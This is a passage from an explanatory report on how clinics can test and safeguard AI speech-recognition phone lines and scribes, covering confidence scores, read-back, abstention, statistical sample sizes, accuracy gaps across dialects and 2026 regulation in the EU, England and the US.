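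Confidence scores for single words are only moderately useful, though. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, low scores flagged 36–64% of the wrong words, and only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong. These figures overstate what a clinic would get, because the researchers picked the best cut-off for each transcript afterwards, while a clinic has to set its cut-off in advance. The figures also exclude 7,489 dropped words, since a word that isn't in the transcript has no score. If the recogniser drops the "not" from "I have not stopped the warfarin", low scores can at best flag the words around it.

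Scores are well calibrated if, for example, words with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. They may be well calibrated on average but not for every accent. If the scores for one accent are too low, callers with that accent have to answer needless questions. If the scores are too high, the system accepts more of its errors for those callers without anyone noticing.

There is little direct evidence on how calibration differs between accents, but there are good reasons to expect that it does. *A Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022) warns that scores can shift for a minority group, which makes a single threshold for everyone a poor choice. That study covers software that checks who is speaking, but the same could happen with transcription. For impaired speech, confidence scores that are low relative to the rest of a dataset can still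 be high in absolute terms. In one dataset in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), the group with below-average confidence still averaged 0.926, so a cut-off of 0.7 would rarely have triggered any action.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors a confidence score misses in accented speech. On clean recordings, the score caught only 13% of the wrong words while wrongly flagging about 1% of the correct ones. A detector trained to find errors from the recogniser's internal activity caught 39% at the same rate of false alarms. The detector's advantage was much smaller on one large set of recordings unlike its training data (30% against 26%), so a clinic would have to test such a detector on its own callers.

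Once the system has found a doubtful word, it can ask the caller to repeat only that part. In *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026), the system quotes the words on either side, as in "I didn't catch what you said between 'I' and 'taking'. Could you repeat it?" A language model is then allowed to change only the words between them. This cut word errors by up to 24% in recordings of meetings and dinner parties. But when the researchers set their detector so that 70% of its flags were right, it found only 10–49% of the wrong tokens, depending on the recordings.

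Asking a caller to repeat a word makes sense if noise covered it. If the caller's pronunciation caused the error, they will probably say it the same way again, so Peng and colleagues' system asks for a spelling or an explanation instead. In their tests with Indian accents, up to three rounds of questions lowered the word error rate from 6.1% to 4.7% when a synthetic voice with clear pronunciation gave the replies. The rate fell only to 5.2% when the replies kept the original speaker's accent, so about a third of the benefit came from the clearer voice.

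### Reading the facts back

Read-back means repeating the captured facts to the caller and asking for confirmation before acting on them. It can catch errors even when the recogniser's confidence score is high, because the caller checks the facts.

The best recent test shows that it helps but is far from sufficient. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 200 tasks, such as collecting a date, an email address or the name of a medication. A simulated caller spelled accurately when asked and corrected any wrong read-back. A task counted as a success only if the system stored exactly the right value three times, once in ordinary conditions, once with heavy noise and once with interruptions.

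When the systems decided what to check, they succeeded on 14–41% of tasks. A fixed script for asking, spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming raised this to 37–54% and added 21–28 seconds per call. These figures understate success on a typical call because the systems had to succeed three times. In ordinary conditions alone, the script raised success from 64% to 87% on easier values and from 44% to 71% on harder ones.

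Medication names had the worst results. Without the script, the systems got them right in all three conditions in 1.7% of cases, compared with 60% for dates. The systems had no list of possible drugs. A clinic could supply the patient's medication list, which should help a great deal, as long as the system can still record a drug that isn't on it.

The systems failed partly because they chose poorly which values to check. OpenAI's system (with its highest reasoning setting) and Google's checked about two-thirds of the values they had got wrong, but also half of those they had got right. Each system's success differed by 15 to 28 points between its best and worst caller voices, yet none checked more often with the voice it handled worst. A clinic should therefore require read-back for every critical fact instead of leaving the choice to the model.

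The systems also corrected only 24–37% of the errors they checked. Some kept the wrong value, and others replaced it with a new made-up one. Values that were wrong at first ended up correct 26% of the time after a read-back alone, 24% after spelling alone, 35% after both and 10% after neither. Harder values may have prompted more checking, so these figures don't measure the exact benefit of each step.

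The read-back itself can contain a mistake. *EVA-Bench* (2026) includes a check for speech that drops a letter from a booking code or turns $150 into $115. Ray and Barres found clear defects in 2–4% of the systems' spoken utterances, but their simulated caller didn't have to listen to the audio, so these defects couldn't affect the results.

The recogniser can also get the caller's reply wrong. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a clinical phone assistant, gives the example of a recogniser that transcribes the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter "C". Recognisers can also output "yes" when nobody has spoken. For a critical fact, a question whose answer contains the fact, such as "Which day did you last take it?", is safer than a yes-or-no question.

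Even a clear read-back depends on the caller paying attention, and an earlier question may make them less attentive. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. People whose assistant had first asked about their preferences spent less time reviewing an answer (55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others) and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

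Some of this difference is probably harmless. The assistant's questions made its answers fit people's preferences, while the other group received randomly chosen options and so had more reason to ask for changes. The share of faulty answers in which people pointed out the error fell from 38% to 30%, which was not statistically significant. But people who had answered questions pointed out the error 23% of the time when it was in a part of the answer that a question had covered, and 37% of the time when it was elsewhere. A caller who has just explained which drug they mean may likewise pay less attention to what the system then says about that drug.

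### Declining to answer

If questions and read-back don't settle a fact, the system can decline to fill in the field. Researchers call this abstention. One possible trigger is disagreement between the model's answers to equivalent wordings. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives a rule for repeated runs of the same task, which also works for rewordings:

agreement = answers that give the most common result ÷ all answers

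In this invented example, a model is given five wordings of each of 100 calls and decides for each wording whether the caller has stopped or started a drug. The system acts on a call only if agreement among the five answers reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of calls on which it acts.

| Agreement required | Coverage | Wrong records | Error rate among records made | Correct records sent to a person |
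|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 15 | 15% | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 7 | 8.8% | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 60% | 3 | 5% | 28 |

The strictest threshold removes 12 of the 15 wrong records, but staff have to handle 40 calls, and in 28 of those the system would have been right. The threshold can't remove the last three, because the model gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. The clinic should also work out coverage separately for each dialect, since a threshold could send most speakers of one dialect to a queue while other callers get an immediate answer.

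Answers can agree and still be wrong. If the recogniser has wrongly written "started", every rewording of that transcript will repeat the error. A model can also give the same wrong answer each time because it has learned something false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement between one model's answers is weaker evidence than agreement with a reliable outside record, which for a clinic could be the patient's chart. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), models gave consistently wrong answers across paraphrases on 60–75% of questions about cause and effect. The paper attributes this to ambiguous questions, but whether the cause was ambiguity or false learning, checking for disagreement would not have caught these errors.

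A second model from another developer may not make the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding disagreement between models to disagreement within one model almost always lowered the error rate at a given coverage. The gain was modest. On two datasets, accuracy at 90% coverage rose by a little over 1.5 percentage points.

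Relying on the model to decide when to decline is risky. In one condition of *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the open model Qwen3-14B got 62% of medical questions right and declined only 1.3%, so it answered more than a third wrongly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared models with doctors at marking clinical answers. The doctors declined more often as the questions got harder, but the two models whose marks were closest to theirs never declined.

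### TRIDENT and the emergency queue

TRIDENT, a design by Galbraith and colleagues, brings in a person sooner when confidence is low. They intend it mainly for disasters, when every dispatcher is busy. A waiting caller describes the emergency for 15 to 30 seconds, and a small computer that works without the internet takes 45 to 60 seconds to process the recording. The system then reorders the queue, but the dispatcher still decides how urgent each case is and what help to send.

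The order depends on recogniser confidence, the urgency of the words and the distress in the voice. A language model classifies the danger described, and a formula turns this into an urgency score out of 100. "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) gets 80, and a pothole gets 10. Another formula estimates distress from the voice's pitch, loudness and unsteadiness.

| Urgent words | Distressed voice | Confidence 0.7 or higher | Confidence below 0.7 |
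|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Routine | Routine, check the audio |
| Yes | No | Elevated | Elevated, listen to the audio |
| No | Yes | Monitor | Immediate |
| Yes | Yes | Immediate | Immediate |

Low confidence changes a call's priority in only one case, when the voice is distressed but the transcript contains nothing urgent. A frightened caller may have shifted into creole that the recogniser can't transcribe, so if the distress score is above 0.8 and confidence is below 0.4, the call goes to the top of the queue after about 12 seconds instead of 55.

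The weakest part of the design is the top row. Someone having a stroke may speak quietly and slur their words. The transcript could then be too garbled to contain anything urgent, and the system might not classify the voice as distressed, so the call would wait in the routine queue. It would be safer for a person to listen promptly to every recording the system can't transcribe.

The evidence so far supports some parts of TRIDENT but not the whole system. Fine-tuning improves recognition of Jamaican Patois. In a review that Galbraith and colleagues cite, 15 of 19 studies found that average pitch rises under stress. In another study they cite, emotion recognition was 63% accurate on a standard set of recordings but only 45.6% accurate on real emergency calls. The idea that low confidence accompanies genuine distress comes from research on how people speak under strain, and nobody has tested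 it on Caribbean emergency calls. Nor has anyone compared the queue order with dispatchers' judgement. Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not optimised the thresholds.

A clinic can use simpler triggers for a transfer, such as a request for a person, a critical fact that is still unclear after two attempts, or any report that a patient has stopped a high-risk drug. The last trigger fails if the recogniser transcribes "stopped" as "started", so it should cover any reported change in a patient's use of such a drug. All of these triggers fail if nobody is free to take the call.

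### Clinicians as the last check

With an AI scribe, the clinician who reads and signs the draft is usually the last safeguard. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at a Californian health system about what they change. The clinicians corrected the names of less common drugs, including chemotherapy drugs, and added negative findings that the draft had left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied. They also restored doubt where the draft had turned "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Some drafts kept an earlier version of the patient's story unless someone explicitly restated the correction.

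Clinicians did much of the editing for reasons other than accuracy. Seventeen of the 30 talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. The interviewers showed them examples of edits, which may have influenced these counts. Still, heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that somebody has checked the facts in a note.

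Clinicians can't report errors in interviews if they didn't notice them. Kuhn and colleagues measured missed errors directly, though not with clinicians. They had 36 people correct transcripts while listening to the recordings, which lowered the word error rate by 47%. Underlining the words in which the speech recognizer had low confidence made no significant difference. The participants had to work in one pass without replaying the audio, so a careful reviewer could do better. But a clinician who reads a draft hours after the visit may have only memory to check it against.

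Some missed errors have harmed patients. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes a case in which older dictation software changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. The paper also cites a study in which AI scribes saved only 34 seconds per note, so replaying a minute of audio for each note would take longer than the time saved.

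Topaz and colleagues call for training clinicians to audit drafts. A clinic could test this training by planting errors in practice notes and counting how many the reviewers find. It could also save reviewers time by linking each drug, dose and "not" in a draft to the few seconds of audio it came from.

### "Off the blood thinners since Tuesday"

The clinic's phone line might handle this caller as follows, though the exchange is invented and untested. The chart lists only one blood thinner, warfarin, but the system still asks, "Which blood thinner have you stopped taking?" The caller replies, "The warfarin." This matches the chart, and the caller gave the name without hearing it first, which is better evidence than a "yes" to "Is that the warfarin?"

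The date is still ambiguous, so the system asks, "When did you last take a tablet?" The caller says, "Monday night." The system reads back, "You've stopped taking warfarin, and you took your last tablet on Monday night. Is that right or wrong?" It waits for one of those two words and doesn't treat silence or a stray "yes" as agreement. When the caller says "Right", it replies, "I'm putting you through to a nurse now", and gives no advice about restarting the drug.

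If the caller doesn't know the name, the system asks them to spell it from the box. If the name on the box isn't in the chart, the system records what the caller said and marks the conflict. After two failed attempts, it leaves the field blank and transfers the call anyway.

The nurse receives the record, the caller's original words and the audio. Before reading any of it aloud, the nurse asks, "Can you tell me what's happened with your tablets?" If the system has misheard something, the nurse may notice it from the caller's own account.

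## Deciding whether the system is reliable enough

Even with follow-up questions, read-backs and transfers to a nurse, some wrong records will get through. Before letting the system answer calls, the clinic has to decide how many it can accept and whether its tests are strong enough to show that the real number is lower.

### Small losses at each stage

Suppose the recogniser keeps a critical fact in 95% of calls, the language model carries it into the record in 97%, and the nurse who reads the record takes it in correctly in 98% (invented figures). If failures at the three stages are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the fact survives in

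0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 90.3%

of calls. About 970 of every 10,000 calls lose it, although no stage fails more than 5% of the time.

Real failures are not independent. A bad line makes it harder for the recogniser to transcribe the call, and the language model then has trouble with the garbled transcript. If all the failures fell on the same calls, only 500 of the 10,000 would lose the fact, compared with 1,000 if no call failed at more than one stage. So 970 is close to the worst case, provided the three percentages hold for real calls.

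Often they don't, because teams tend to test each stage separately. If the tester measured the language model's 97% on clean, typed transcripts, its rate on real ones may be lower. At 90%, the chain would lose the fact in about 1,620 calls. Later stages can also correct earlier errors, as when a nurse notices that the record contradicts the chart. Multiplying the rates is good enough for a rough estimate early in a project, but the clinic should base its decision on tests of whole calls, from the caller's voice to what the nurse understands.

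### What a 2% failure rate can hide

Suppose those tests show that 2% of calls fail. The rate could be 2% for everyone, or it could be 1% for nine-tenths of callers and 11% for the rest:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

If a system fails on 200 of 10,000 calls, 110 of those failures could fall on 1,000 people, who might be the speakers of one dialect. The clinic can't tell from the average failure rate whether failures are concentrated in this way.

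The clinic may miss a high failure rate even when it breaks down the results by group, if the group is small. If only six of 300 test calls come from dialect speakers and the system fails 11% of the time for them, there is about a 50% chance that all six calls succeed (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). The clinic should therefore choose the groups it cares about before the test and recruit enough people from each.

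### How many calls without a failure?

A perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent calls all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, and for small p the answer is very nearly

p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent calls, none of which failed | Failure rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
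|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule applies to each group separately. If all 300 test calls succeed and 30 of them came from dialect speakers, the clinic has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1% for a similar mix of callers, but only that it is below about 10% for dialect speakers. Showing a rate below 1% for each of six groups would take 1,800 calls without a failure, 300 from each group.

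One failure in 300 calls raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the clinic would then need about 475 calls in total, with no second failure, to get back below 1%. If the supplier fixes the fault, the clinic should test the system on new calls, because the supplier has now adjusted it to the original 300.

Recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, but real calls can provide some of the data. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways to confirm performance that the US Food and Drug Administration is considering. One is shadow deployment, in which the system processes real cases but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. A clinic could have staff answer the phone as usual while the system fills in a second record. Someone would still have to listen to the recordings to check which record is right.

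Even this won't establish very low error rates. Showing that the system wrongly records a stopped drug in fewer than one in 100,000 calls would take about 300,000 calls without a failure. When errors must be that rare, it makes more sense to restrict what the system may do alone, for instance by having a nurse confirm every reported change to a high-risk drug.

### More wordings or more questions

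A tester who is short of cases can reword the existing ones, but each extra wording adds little new information about the failure rate. If the system gets one wording of a question right, it will probably get the others right too. Five wordings of 300 questions therefore give 1,500 answers, but far less information than 1,500 independent cases would.

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

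effective sample size = k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of questions, m is the number of wordings of each, and ρ is the correlation between results for two wordings of the same question. With a correlation of 0.7,

300 × 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 395

So the 1,200 additional answers add the equivalent of about 95 cases. Even an unlimited number of wordings would bring the total to only 300 ÷ 0.7, or about 429 cases. If all 1,500 answers were right, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below roughly 0.8%, compared with 0.2% for 1,500 independent cases.

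The tester can estimate the correlation from the brittleness score, because the correlation is roughly the share of the variance that doesn't come from wording. A score of 30% therefore means a correlation of about 0.7. If every result is correct, there is no variance to divide up, so the tester would have to take the correlation from an earlier test.

The clinic still needs extra wordings to measure strict accuracy, but new questions are much better for estimating how often the system fails.

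The same correction applies to several calls from one participant or several facts from one call. When Fox and colleagues audited three AI scribes, their reviewers confirmed 10.48% of 5,898 possible errors, many of which came from the same consultations. Treating these as independent gives a plausible range of 9.7% to 11.3%. Fox and colleagues' main reported range is about twice as wide, at 8.9% to 12.1%, so the 5,898 possible errors gave only as much precision as about 1,400 independent ones. A vendor that ignores this overlap can make its error rate look much more certain than it is.

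### Setting the bar

The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A clinic might tolerate a system that books 2% of appointments on the wrong day, but not one that reverses "stopped" and "started" in 2% of warfarin records.

It helps to put the costs of different errors on one scale. Suppose the clinic's doctors judge that failing to transfer an urgent call does 100 times as much harm as transferring a routine one. If a call has a probability p of being urgent, the expected harm is 100p without a transfer and 1 − p with one. Transferring is better whenever

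100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101

so the system should transfer any call with at least about a 1% chance of being urgent. If the doctors had chosen a ratio of ten, the threshold would be about 9%.

The doctors will mostly have to choose the ratio by judgement. Atiku and colleagues found little research linking the accuracy of clinical speech recognition to patient safety or diagnosis. According to Mondaq, the FDA's discussion paper also treats weighing missed against needless escalations as a difficult case.

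How reliable the system needs to be also depends on how well the present arrangement works. Staff mishear callers too, and older software had many faults. In one emergency department study that Atiku and colleagues cite, 71% of notes made with speech recognition contained at least one error.

For AI scribes, the available comparisons mostly favour people. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its own scribe's notes and in 20% of notes that doctors wrote about the same visits. They also cite a study by Reddy and colleagues, in which 30 raters, unaware of who had written each note, scored 11 scribes below 18 human note-takers on every measure. But those raters used a version of a scale that has produced poor agreement between raters. When two people used the original scale to rate each of 220 emergency department notes, the correlation between their scores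 was only 0.07. A clinic comparing its system with its staff should mark both sets of records by the same written rules, since a different standard can change an error rate severalfold.

A clinic also has to count callers who get no answer. In this invented example, 1,000 callers want to report that they have stopped a high-risk drug, and 100 of them speak a dialect that the system handles badly.

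| Arrangement | Reports lost, other callers (of 900) | Reports lost, dialect speakers (of 100) | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answer everyone | 150 | 17 | 167 |
| System answers everyone | 44 | 32 | 76 |
| System answers most, staff answer dialect speakers | 44 | 7 | 51 |

With staff alone, 15% of callers hang up in the queue, and staff get 2% of the remaining reports wrong. With the system, 20% of dialect speakers hang up, and it gets 15% of their reports wrong. For other callers, those figures are 2% and 3%. In the last row, staff have fewer calls to answer, so only 5% of dialect speakers hang up while waiting.

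The system makes more mistakes than the staff in every group, but it loses fewer than half as many reports overall because it answers calls they miss. The totals somewhat overstate its advantage, because a caller who hangs up knows that the message didn't get through and can ring again, whereas a caller whose report the system has reversed will probably do nothing. The clinic might therefore give a wrong record more weight than an unanswered call.

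### Release where it works, or hold it back?

In the second row, the other callers do much better than before, but the dialect speakers lose nearly twice as many reports. People disagree about whether a clinic may release such a system.

The case for release is that holding the system back would deprive the 900 callers of about 106 reports without fixing the service for anyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a related argument about regulation in general, warning that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would gain from faster approval, but delay also harms patients.

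The case against release is that a clinic owes care to each patient, and shorter queues for others don't compensate a person who has a clot because the system misheard them. The dialect speakers may already get worse care elsewhere. Most of the accent gaps that Metzger and colleagues measured did not reliably shrink over four years, so the next version may not close this gap. A clinic that releases the system to everyone also has less reason to pay for a fix, and if it cuts its phone staff, the dialect speakers have no alternative to the system.

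If the third arrangement is possible, it removes much of the disagreement, because every group does better than it did with staff alone. It only works if callers can reach a person without going through the system first and without waiting longer. The clinic can offer everyone this choice at the start of the call and transfer anyone whose speech the system twice fails to recognize. It shouldn't use software to predict from callers' accents who needs a person, since the predictions would be wrong for some callers and others would reasonably resent them. Some dialect speakers will still stay with the system and get a wrong record, so the actual result would be somewhere between the second and third rows.

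A clinic that can provide this should release the system. If it can't, and its own figures show one group doing worse than before, it should wait.

The comparison is different where there is no service to replace, as at a clinic where nobody answers the phone at night. A system that loses a third of one group's reports may be better than no answer. It could also be worse, if people who would otherwise have gone to hospital trust it and stay at home. The clinic would need to find out what callers do now when nobody answers.

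### After an update

A decision to release applies to the version that the clinic tested. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many products rely on another company's AI, which may change after release. The clinic may not know that it has changed. Fox and colleagues audited three scribes and received no version number for any of them, so they could identify the products only by the dates when the notes were produced.

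The contract should therefore require notice of every change to the recogniser, the language model or the instructions. The clinic can also run a fixed set of recorded calls through the system every week and look for changes in the output. The supplier should never receive these recordings, because it might tune the system to them.

After an update, the tester should repeat the full test for each group, because a newer recogniser can be much worse than the old one for some accents. The average failure rate can hide this. Suppose an update lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% for nine-tenths of callers and raises it from 11% to 14% for the rest. The overall rate falls from 2% to 1.85%, so the supplier can truthfully report an improvement.

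Running the same calls through both versions makes small changes easier to detect, because the tester can ignore every call whose result stayed the same. If 12 results changed and 10 of them got worse, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

Recorded calls won't include new drug names or reflect changes in who rings, so the clinic also has to check live calls. If a person checks 60 randomly chosen calls a month and dialect speakers make 10% of the calls, only about six will be theirs. It is better to check 30 from dialect speakers and 30 from everyone else, then weight the results by each group's share of calls to get the overall rate. To identify the groups, the clinic can ask patients to volunteer the information when they register. It should also track hang-ups, repetitions and transfers for each group, since people who give up leave no record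 to check.

If the clinic checks 30 calls a month and the true failure rate is 11%, it has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure in a month. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 26%. The clinic would need ten months without a failure to support a rate below 1%. Monitoring can therefore expose a large gap quickly, but it is slow to detect rare errors, and it detects them only after they have happened to real patients. The clinic should decide in advance what would make it switch the system off, such as one reversed record for a high-risk drug that reached a nurse unmarked, because after months of shorter queues it will be tempting to explain such a record away.

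### Official requirements in late 2026

The main official texts in Europe, England and the United States leave most of these choices to the organisations that build and use the systems.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it. This requirement seems to cover a system that gives different answers to equivalent wordings. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level.

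The article doesn't apply yet. In a law signed on 8 July 2026, the European Union set two starting dates for the rules on high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, which include classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment

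Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic that buys a system in 2026 therefore can't assume its supplier will ever have to meet Article 15.

NHS England gives more practical advice, though only for AI scribes. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells health organisations to confirm that a product works well for people with different accents. It also tells them to audit notes regularly and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. Users must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. Organisations also need a hazard log and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the product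 is safe enough for its setting.

NHS England leaves organisations to define their own measures of accuracy. It keeps a register of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete, so a listing doesn't prove that a scribe is accurate. Products that use generative AI to summarise a consultation probably count as medical devices, and the register requires at least the lowest class of registration with the UK's device regulator.

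The guidance limits pilots to four months and doesn't exempt them from the other requirements. If a clinic checked 30 notes a month from one accent group, a four-month pilot would give it 120 notes. If it found no failures in them, it could estimate that the failure rate for that group is below about 2.5%.

In the United States, the FDA has not yet decided how to regulate these systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it said is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to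 evaluate the finished product, no matter who made the underlying model. The discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This could work for errors that are common and easy to undo, but monitoring would often find a reversed warfarin record too late.

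An earlier FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes advice on validating performance, but it is a draft marked as not for implementation. The agency has final guidance, in a version dated August 2025, on predetermined change control plans. In these plans, a manufacturer applying for authorisation describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans further AI guidance in its 2027 fiscal year.
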